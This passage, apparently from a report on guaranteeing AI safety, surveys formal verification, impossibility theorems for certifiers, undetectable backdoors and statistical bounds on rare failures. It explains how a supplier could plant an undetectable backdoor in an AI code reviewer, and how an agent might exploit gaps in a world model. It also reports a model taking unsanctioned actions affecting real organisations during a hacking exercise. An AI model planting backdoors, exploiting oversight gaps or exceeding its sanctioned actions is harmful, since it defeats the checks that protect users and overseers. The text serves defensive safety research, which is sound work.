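All three forms depend on the model being right, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the doubt this adds. If the model has a probability of at most p of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1−p)ⁿ. If there is a one in 10,000 chance each day that something happens in the payments company that the model doesn't allow for, the chance over 30 days is about 0.3%, or 3,000 times the one-in-a-million risk in the deployment bound. Nearly all the remaining doubt is then about the model, so a better verifier would hardly reduce it.

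### A proof about braking

One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, and its world model covers the road, the weather and other road users. Safety can be easier to define for the whole car than for its parts. For example, "never hit the car in front" is simple to formalise, but nobody has a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image.

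A small piece of such a proof needs only school physics. Suppose two cars travel one behind the other at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the world model contains three assumptions:

- The car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s².
- The self-driving car can always brake at 6 m/s² or more.
- It starts to brake within half a second of the car in front.

The car in front then needs at least 30²/(2 × 8) = 56.25 metres to stop. The self-driving car needs at most 30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 90 metres. The self-driving car is always at least as fast as the car in front while they brake, so the gap is smallest when both have stopped, and a starting gap of 90 − 56.25 = 33.75 metres is enough. If the controller always keeps 35 metres, the self-driving car cannot hit the car in front, however that car brakes within the limit.

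| Event | Gap needed | Actual gap | Does the model allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² | 33.75 m | 35 m | Yes |
| Ice halves the braking of both cars | 52.5 m | 35 m | No |
| The car in front hits a lorry and stops dead | 90 m | 35 m | No |
| Another driver cuts in 15 m ahead, then brakes at 8 m/s² | 33.75 m | 15 m | No |

The proof rules out a controller that follows too closely or brakes too late, faults that programmers might well introduce. It doesn't rule out the cases in the last three rows. The bottom row shows what could happen if drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars, as in the traffic research that Dalrymple and colleagues cite. The car hits the other one at a speed difference of about 30 km/h, even though the theorem is still true.

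An engineer can add the cut-in to the model, but the guarantee then limits how fast the self-driving car can go. To be safe when a car doing 108 km/h cuts in 15 metres ahead and brakes at 8 m/s², it could go no faster than about 95 km/h. It would have to keep to that limit all the time, because another driver might cut in at any moment. If the model includes everything other drivers could physically do, the car can't drive at all.

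The paper's example therefore includes monitors that check the model's assumptions while the car drives. If an assumption fails, the monitors hand over to a backup system, which has a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions. A monitor would detect the car 15 metres ahead almost at once, but the backup would need several seconds to open the gap. The original guarantee does not apply during those seconds.

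### Provably compliant systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already proposed a broader scheme. They call a system provably compliant if it provably meets a formal specification, and they want such systems at every layer of society's infrastructure. Chips would run only software that carries a proof of its own compliance. Devices such as drones and DNA synthesis machines would contain secure hardware that checks a "provable contract" before each action. Higher-level contracts would set the rules for changing other contracts, for instance by a vote.

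One proposal gives the example of a terrorist group that wants to make and release a virus. An AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, and neither the synthesis machine nor the drones meant to spread the virus would start without a proof of safety. The AI that proposes an action doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the hardware checks the proof.

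They also expect that the powerful software society deploys will mostly not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Networks would discover the algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because the strength of neural networks is in learning, not in running what they have learned. So far, researchers have explained only tiny networks well enough for proofs, and those networks do things like adding numbers on a clock.

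"Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" argues that society can control AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across the board, only if its infrastructure has safety proofs. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, some sequence of events violates it. A sufficiently capable and malicious AI may find that sequence and use it. The paper also argues that society needs to see the proofs, because an adversary can manipulate any other kind of evidence.

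The logic is right for a machine that someone has fully described, but the step from "a violation exists" to "an adversary may find it" is weak. For example, an attacker can get into any system protected by a 256-bit key by guessing the key, so "nobody without the key gets in" is false and can't be proved, but there are about 10⁷⁷ keys to try, and no AI will guess the right one. The owner needs a bound on the probability of a correct guess, which Dalrymple and colleagues allow. The theorem also sets no limit on the length of a proof, so a property may have a proof that is too long for anyone to find.

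### The case against

In 2024 critics of both proposals argued that strong guarantees about the physical world were not achievable in the near future. They gave three reasons, and each would be a serious obstacle on its own.

A proof works on symbols, so someone first has to describe the relevant part of the world in symbols, and the rules we have for how the world behaves are incomplete. Biology, for example, has no set of rules from which one could deduce what a new virus does to a human body. When engineers verify physical systems, their proofs are mostly about the software. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The results ruled out certain bugs in the program but did not prove that the rover would land safely.

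Even perfect rules can't predict anything without the initial conditions, meaning the present state of the world, and these are unknown. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would take about a million times that. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data, with allowance for uncertainty.

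The proofs take too much work. Verification took scarce experts years, and AI that could do it for them might not arrive before dangerous AI does. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves note that an AI may need to be at the level of AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) adds objections from someone who likes formal methods and maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. Hatfield-Dodds considers the weights of even a small language model far too large to verify. Verifiers also often treat the numbers in a network as exact real numbers, while a computer rounds them, and he thinks this makes their conclusions irrelevant. That is a strong objection to proofs about networks, but it doesn't apply to proofs about a network's outputs, which both proposals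 allow.

His second objection is that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The shift is useful in the braking example, because engineers can measure how hard cars brake much more easily than they can test every traffic situation. It helps little with DNA because, he says, proving that a sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

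He supports using AI to write verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If a company releases an AI that is only a tool, a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

### Replies, and what cheap proofs have changed

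Omohundro answers the first two premises by saying that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so nobody has to prove things about arbitrary machines. He and Tegmark call for hardware built for inspection, and for starting with properties that are simple to state, such as that nobody can log in without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both men, mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires a list of sequences but no simulation of the human body, so some of the criticism addressed a harder task than the proposals need. But such a machine would still make a dangerous virus that is not on the list, so it would fall short of the designs "provably safe for humans" that the 2023 paper promised.

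Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a planner can notice a surprise and try something else, while a guarantee depends on a model that accounts for surprises in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues add that current physics is completely accurate in many domains. That may be so, but engineers measure the grip of a tyre rather than derive it from particle physics, and their measurements hold only for the tyres and roads they tested.

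Omohundro has largely turned out to be right about cost. He and Tegmark predicted in 2023 that AI might soon prove properties of programs far faster than people could, and that humans would only need to understand the specification and the checker. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, says formal verification was too expensive for almost everyone until now. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, using consumer AI subscriptions, built and verified a complete system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. That person specialized in formal methods, so others may take longer, but few people in 2024 would have thought it possible.

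Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help much with getting the specification right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI translates ordinary language into formal language, the result is usually well formed but often doesn't mean what the original meant. Even the login property is less simple than it looks, because an attacker who tricks an employee out of a password has valid credentials. The survey also discusses a test in which a checker stopped most of the unsafe actions that AI agents attempted, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely.

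They help least with the world model. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, points out that modern programs are parts of larger systems spread across organisations that don't share their code. The payments company can't see the code of the banks and card networks it exchanges data with, however intelligent its AI is, so it has to guess at their behaviour or allow for anything when it builds its model. As of late 2026, the third premise mostly no longer holds for software, but the first two still hold for anything that involves bodies, crowds or other people's computers.

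### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives its budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas like energy grids under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before anyone uses them.

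The programme has since changed course twice. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop AI that could use the programme's tools, but Dalrymple cancelled this. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved the programme's main effort to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann is now the director, and Dalrymple advises.

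Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, with open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

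ARIA's stated reasons for the change are that AI advanced faster than it expected and that results in software come sooner, not that the critics were right about the physical world. ARIA also still funds work on world models, and its *Funded projects* page lists several active theory projects on the subject. But the programme has chosen demonstrations where the model differs least from the world, and it has not yet produced a guarantee about something like a working power grid. Ammann herself expects that as proofs become more common, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which humans will have to examine carefully.

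### World models under the three tests

A proof or a sound bound holds in full once someone has found it, even with finite computing power, but an asymptotic estimate does not. Proofs and sound bounds are hard to find because the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no fact in the model, so a model with only 100 such facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Ammann doubts that anyone can find a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and hopes to use certificates instead. One kind of certificate is a function that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative at the start, and cannot be raised above zero by any step the model allows. For the two cars, it is roughly the gap needed minus the actual gap. An AI can search for such a function by training a network, and a simpler program can check it.

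Unlike a test record, the guarantee still holds when conditions change, as long as the proof's model of the world allows for the change. If the model doesn't cover the change, the guarantee no longer applies, and without a monitor nobody may notice. For example, if the payments company starts sending its logs to a new analytics supplier, the deployment bound no longer applies to the company, even though the agent and the code haven't changed.

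The proof covers everything an adversary can do within the model. Verified software has a good record against attackers. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including attacks on a helicopter that carries people. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals requires the same kind of trial for every system it funds. But an adversary will look for whatever the model leaves out, and one who finds a gap can choose when to make the model wrong. This undermines the formula (1−p)ⁿ, because p no longer measures how often the model happens to be wrong. The payments agent is well placed to find such a gap, since it works on the system every day and may know about the new supplier before the people who maintain the model do.

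## Limits on every certification procedure

A proof about the payments company's filter, or about one change to its code, covers only that filter or that change. With 1,300 changes a week, the company would prefer a universal certifier, a procedure that takes any change or any AI system and always answers correctly whether it is safe. Several theorems show that such a procedure cannot exist or would be too slow to use. These theorems fall well short of showing that nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI system, though people sometimes cite them as evidence for that.

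### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program.

The halting problem limits every certification procedure. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a payments agent submits a change that runs some unrelated program and, if that program stops, publishes the customer database. The change exposes records if and only if the unrelated program stops, so a certifier that judged every such change correctly would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

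*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers in turn, from 4 upward, and does something forbidden only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the paper describes the conjecture as still open in November 2026.

The theorem doesn't cover structural properties of a program. An algorithm can decide, for example, whether a machine has at most 100 states, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs, and checkers that reject whatever they can't prove. The payments company can reject the Goldbach program without knowing whether the conjecture is true.

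Anyone can confirm that a program breaks a prohibition by running it until it does, but Pérez-Acle shows that no system of checkable evidence can confirm the safety of every safe program. Confidentiality, which he defines as publishing the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds, is harder because there is no general way to confirm leaks either. If one run has published less than the other so far, an observer can't tell whether it has stopped or is merely slow. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were adversarial rather than typical. This is encouraging for certifying ordinary code, but a malicious agent could write a hard case on purpose.

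### Finite machines

Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited time and memory. Deployed language models read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision, so it does not strictly apply to them, as Agarwal concedes. In principle, someone could run such a model on every possible input, but a model that reads up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them.

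Cleverer methods than trying every input also have limits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that no algorithm can decide whether any input makes a transformer give a certain output, for the idealised transformers that theorists often study. An algorithm can decide this for transformers with fixed precision, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that the memory needed can also grow exponentially for basic questions, such as whether two transformers always give the same output.

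An agent runs a model in a loop and can keep notes in files. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a network only four neurons wide can carry out any computation when it runs in a loop. Real storage is finite, and a time limit makes every property decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run for almost the whole time limit on some programs, so checking a program that may run for a month can take almost a month.

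Hatfield-Dodds's objection to verifiers that assume exact arithmetic is also based on limited precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which a computer using single precision evaluates as 0 instead of 1. A verifier can therefore be sound for a network in exact arithmetic and still accept one that is unsafe when it runs on the company's servers.

### The NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks

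Verifying a ReLU network usually means checking whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output, where linear inequalities define both the range and the forbidden outputs. For the two-neuron network that decides which changes need a reviewer, the question was whether any x between −1 and 1 gives a score above 1.5.

This problem is NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that seem hard. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists (written P ≠ NP).

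The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when all three are 0. A network can combine many such conditions and report whether an input satisfies them all. Asking whether the network can ever report success is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

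The 2017 *Reluplex* paper claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. They also proved that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from the number of cases a verifier creates when it splits neurons into active and inactive. A network with 20 ReLU neurons has at most 2²⁰ cases, about a million, so it is easy to verify however many inputs it has.

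The problem remains hard when made more realistic. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, proved that verification is still NP-complete for networks with fixed precision. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that adding a little random noise to the weights doesn't make the problem easy either, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. He adds that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. NP-hardness means that every exact method will be slow on some networks, but those need not be the ones people want to verify, which is why tools like α,β-CROWN are useful.

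### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that two barriers prevent any procedure from being sound, complete and tractable at once over an open-ended domain, meaning one with no limit on the inputs a system might receive. The "semantic barrier" is that Rice's theorem and NP-hardness prevent a sound and complete procedure from being tractable. The "statistical barrier" is that a tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs, so if it is sound, it must reject some safe systems.

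Her example is a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. She calls it aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so its cut-off must be at most 0.05. A classifier with a cut-off of 0.04 is aligned and one with a cut-off of 0.06 is not, but they disagree only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same nine answers from both. It is unsound if it accepts both and incomplete if it rejects both.

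Any two of the three properties are achievable together:

| Properties | Procedure for the classifier | Drawback | Practical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Try every fraction between 0 and 1 | Never finishes | Exact solvers such as Reluplex |
| Sound and tractable | Try 0.03 and accept if the output is 1 | Rejects the cut-off 0.04 | Interval bounds |
| Complete and tractable | Accept every classifier | Accepts a cut-off of 0.99 | A pass mark on a reward score |

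For the sound and tractable pair, Agarwal suggests a tool that computes bounds over part of the range, but a single query shows the same trade-off. Her practical counterpart for the complete and tractable pair, a reward score, is only loosely complete because a safe system can also receive a failing score.

She also trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. Interval bounds certified up to 49% of the square, but not 64% or more. This is weak evidence for an impossibility, because cutting the square into pieces would have tightened the bounds. The network also had an accuracy of 95% on a grid of points, so it may not have output at least 0.5 everywhere.

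### Reading the parameter

The statistical barrier assumes that a verifier can only test inputs. A verifier with access to the classifier can instead read its cut-off and compare it with 0.05. This one-step check is sound, complete and tractable for every classifier of this kind. Even a verifier that can only test inputs could tell Agarwal's two classifiers apart with one query at 0.05, where the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Her general bound avoids this by setting the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its queries, whereas a real verifier knows the specification in advance.

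If P = NP, the statistical barrier would not remain for a verifier that can read the network, although Agarwal maintains that it would. The problem that Sälzer and Lange studied covers a continuous range with infinitely many inputs, and if P = NP, it would have a fast, sound and complete method. The proof about the filter also covers infinitely many lists of records without trying any of them.

The trilemma still holds, because the semantic barrier is enough to establish it. If a sound and complete procedure is never tractable, then no procedure has all three properties. The statistical barrier still applies to people who can only query a system, such as the customers of an AI company that keeps its model's weights secret, because they have to rely on a sample of its responses.

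### One system built for checking

The trilemma is about procedures that must handle every system in a large class, so Omohundro's reply that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify also applies here. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It can allow or refuse any program that falls in neither group. The company could promise to accept changes that read customer data only through the filter, and refuse all others. It would lose some harmless changes, including those that developers could have rewritten to use the filter.

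Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can check one fixed, finite system, but argues that this doesn't help with an AI that rewrites itself. He proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next modification, and concludes that only narrow systems can keep their certificates. This is Rice's theorem applied to modifications, and like Rice's theorem, it doesn't rule out a system that refuses every modification that lacks a proof of safety. He would reasonably count those refusals as a sacrifice, but his theorem doesn't establish how many useful modifications the system would lose.

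### Safety, trust and general intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define the three terms as follows:

- Safe: the system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- Trusted: people assume that the system is safe.
- Generally intelligent: whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

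The simplest version of the proof uses a program G that asks the AI system, A, about G itself:

```
G:
    if A(G) == "G stops":
        run forever
    else:
        stop
```

If A answers that G stops, G runs forever and A has made a false claim. A safe system therefore never gives this answer, and so G stops. People who trust A can follow this argument, but A cannot give the correct answer, so by the definition it is not generally intelligent.

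The proof is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. A single failure disqualifies a system, even if it solves every other problem humans can solve. Humans would fail a similar test, since nobody can truthfully answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior.

Trust matters because people can't prove that G stops without assuming that A is safe. A could still prove "if A is safe, G stops". A second AI system that assumes A is safe could also answer the question about G, but it would then fail on a program that refers to the second system.

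Relaxing the definition of safety helps less than one might expect. One relaxed version lets a system give probabilities that differ from the true ones by up to 0.25. For every such system that always finishes, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% but for which the system gives no answer. Another version uses a time limit. In that case, there is a program that provably doesn't stop within the limit, but the system can only confirm this if it runs for almost that long itself.

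These limits would matter little to the payments company. "Safe" here means making no false claims, so a system could meet the definition and still leak the database. The company can also reject any change whose code queries the AI reviewer about that same change.

### Undetectable backdoors

Hard cases matter more when someone can produce them at will. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key alter an input slightly and so get the output they want. For example, the company that supplies the payments company's AI reviewer could make it approve any change with a certain pattern of spaces. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that backdoors can be undetectable, in two senses that depend on what the observer can see:

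| What the observer sees | Models covered | What the observer can't do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | Find even one input where the backdoored model differs from the original | One-way functions exist: easy to compute, hard to reverse |
| All the weights and training data | Two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer | Tell whether the model has a backdoor | For one kind, certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard; for the other, the "planted clique" problem is |

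Both results apply only to observers with realistic computing power, and someone with unlimited time could find the backdoor. If an assumption proves false, the result that relies on it no longer holds. In the result for any classifier, people who read the weights can see the backdoor's mechanism but can't find an input that triggers it.

The result about weights is more damaging for certification. A network with no weak points and a network in which every input has one can be indistinguishable to any fast verifier. A fast verifier that is sound has to reject the second, so it also has to reject almost all networks of the first kind. NP-hardness implies only that hard cases exist, whereas this result means a dishonest supplier can deliberately make one. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that detecting backdoors is also very hard in the worst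 case, and explains that neither result implies the other.

So far, the proof for observers who see the weights covers only simple networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors would survive further training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned training data can't get this kind of protection. If training can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise them the same way.

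Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that don't require finding the backdoor. In their attack on simple networks, the supplier tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so a customer could provide those numbers and demand a proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. This works if the supplier only provides computing power, but not if the customer also depends on its expertise. The customer could also add random noise to each input and average the answers, which cancels alterations that are small compared with the noise. However, a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to use larger alterations.

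## Statistical bounds from test results

The payments company may be unable to verify the model behind its agent, but it can run the agent many times and count the failures. If the tests are a fair sample of the agent's future tasks, the company can use the count to bound the failure rate without knowing how the agent works.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent exposes a customer record in a share p of its tasks. If the tests are independent, it passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a bound at 95% confidence, the company looks for the p at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

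(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0998%, or about 0.1%.

That is a weak bound for a widely used product. The table shows what each bound would permit if other companies bought the agent and together used it ten million times a day. It also shows how long the tests would take if each lasted ten minutes and 1,000 ran at once.

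| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures still permitted | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 a day | 30 minutes |
| One in a million | 3 million | 10 a day | 3 weeks |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every 100 days | 57 years |

Three billion runs is a plausible number for a chatbot. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. But someone or something must also check the result of each test, and a task for a coding agent takes much longer than a chat message.

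Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% replaces the 3 in 3/n with 6.9, so the company needs only 2.3 times as many tests for the same bound. Making the bound on the failure rate ten times smaller always takes ten times as many tests.

The 95% describes the test procedure. An agent with a failure rate above 0.1% passes less than 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that an agent which has passed is 95% likely to have a failure rate below 0.1%. The difference matters if the company tests several versions. If it tests 20, each with a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, and plans to release the first one with a clean record, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. PAC bounds, which apply to rules chosen using the data, correct for this kind of selection.

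The tests also have to be independent. If the company made its 3,000 tasks by writing 30 templates and varying the names and amounts in each, the agent may pass or fail all 100 versions of a template together. In the worst case, the company has effectively run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

### When some tests fail

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, extends the same reasoning to records with failures. For x failures in n tests, the upper limit is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would have that probability. Together, the limits give 95% confidence, whatever the true rate is.

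For example, in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The observed rate is 21%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 10% to 36%. The interval applies only to further runs of that exercise in that configuration.

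With no failures, the two-sided interval has an upper limit of about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because it reserves half of the 5% for a lower limit that is zero anyway. A company that only needs an upper limit can use the whole 5% for it, as the rule of three does. Failures then raise the bound as follows:

| Failures in 3,000 tests | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Tests needed for a limit of 0.1% |
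|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 7,800 |

The company can therefore still get a useful bound after one failure, but it has to decide on the number of tests beforehand. If it extends the testing whenever the result is disappointing, it gives an unsafe agent extra chances to pass. If it retrains the agent to remove the fault, it has a new agent and has to start counting again.

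### Estimates of rarer failures

Several methods can reach failure rates far below 3/n, but most of them produce an estimate rather than a bound with a known chance of being wrong. The estimate may be far too low without any sign of it.

Importance sampling takes samples from a modified model that fails more often, then corrects for the modification. If the original model produces a failing output with probability p and the modified model produces it with probability q, each occurrence counts as p/q of a failure. For example, a failing output that the modification made 100,000 times as likely counts as 1/100,000 of a failure.

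In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) create the modified model by adjusting the original model's weights. An automatic score guides the adjustment towards the failure, while a penalty limits it when a few samples start to dominate the result. They tested this in two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. Some of these events were as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for the adjustment.

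On the smaller model, each estimate took only 128 samples once the modified model was ready. For events with a probability below one in ten million, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability on average. If the estimate is one in 100 million, the true probability could easily be one in 6 million. These estimates help in deciding where to look for problems, and ordinary sampling could not have produced them. But nobody has shown that the same error applies to events whose probability is unknown.

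Such an estimate can be far too low if the modified agent makes only some kinds of failure more often. Suppose the payments agent can expose records by writing them to a log, with probability one in ten million, or by attaching them to a bug report, with probability nine in ten million, so its true failure rate is one in a million. The modified agent writes records to logs in 10% of its runs but attaches them to bug reports no more often than before. In 1,000 runs it produces about 100 log failures, each of which counts as one millionth of a failure. The estimate is therefore one in ten million, a tenth of the true rate, and repeating the experiment will almost always give a similar answer.

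The method is still unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average. About once in 1,100 experiments, a bug report failure appears and the estimate jumps to one in 1,000, which offsets the estimates that were too low. The company could restore a sound bound by including ordinary runs of the original agent, but that bound is again about 3 divided by the number of ordinary runs.

*Splitting* divides a rare event into stages. If one run in 100 reads customer data, one in 100 of those writes it to a file, and one in 100 of those sends the file outside the company, the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million. The company can save the runs that complete a stage, copy them and continue from there. With 10,000 runs per stage, about 100 would complete each one. If the company instead did 30,000 runs from start to finish, it would probably never see the whole sequence.

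Liu and colleagues apply this to text. They pause a model at several points while it writes many responses, use its internal activity to group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end badly, and continue equal numbers from each group. Suppose two of 100 unfinished responses, which together carry 2% of the probability, look suspicious. The method might replace them with 50 copies that carry 0.04% each. If five of the 50 end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 0.2%.

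Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for any number of samples and any grouping, though poor grouping makes it less precise. But they know the distribution of its errors only in the limit of many samples, and a finite experiment can still give an estimate of zero if no suspicious response remains at the end.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies a third approach, borrowed from physics, to a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories. A program repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or discards the change so that the text gradually becomes unusually hard to read. It does this with several strengths of bias towards such text and combines the results. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method found no examples of events with verified probabilities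 below about one in 100,000, because small edits to a text rarely reach an isolated kind of failure.

### ARC's low-probability estimation

All these methods need to produce the failure at least once. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, has studied whether one can estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has seen. In 2025 Wu and Hilton posed a simple version of the problem, which was to estimate how often a small language model ranks one particular token highest as the next one, given random inputs from a known distribution. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

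*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the two approaches that Wu and Hilton took. The first, importance sampling over inputs, often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and so returned zero. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, needs no such input. It records the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for each of a set of ordinary inputs. It then splits each list into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, and combines every part with every remainder. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these in which the target token scores highest.

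This could help with backdoors whose triggers the defender cannot find. But it treats the two parts as independent, and although the calculation removes simple correlations between them, they can still depend on each other in other ways. Parulekar and Liu find that it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Their own method, which combines splitting with the model's internal activity, was less biased. It also did better on models with one and four layers when they penalised errors in both directions about equally. ARC's method could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily.

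For safety, an estimate that is usually too high is better than one that is sometimes far too low. But the first kind isn't an upper bound, because nobody has proved how often it is too low.

Extrapolation from the tail uses how often the worst test prompts produce a failure to predict how often the worst prompts in a larger set will. If the worst of 100 prompts produces a failure once in a million responses, and the worst of 10,000 does so once in 10,000, one might expect the worst of a million to do so once in 100. Dorman and colleagues report that Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from a small set of test prompts to a much larger set of deployment prompts for Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. The forecast depends on the pattern continuing. An agent that fails only when it sees a certain phrase would show no pattern until someone used that phrase.

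### A sound lower bound

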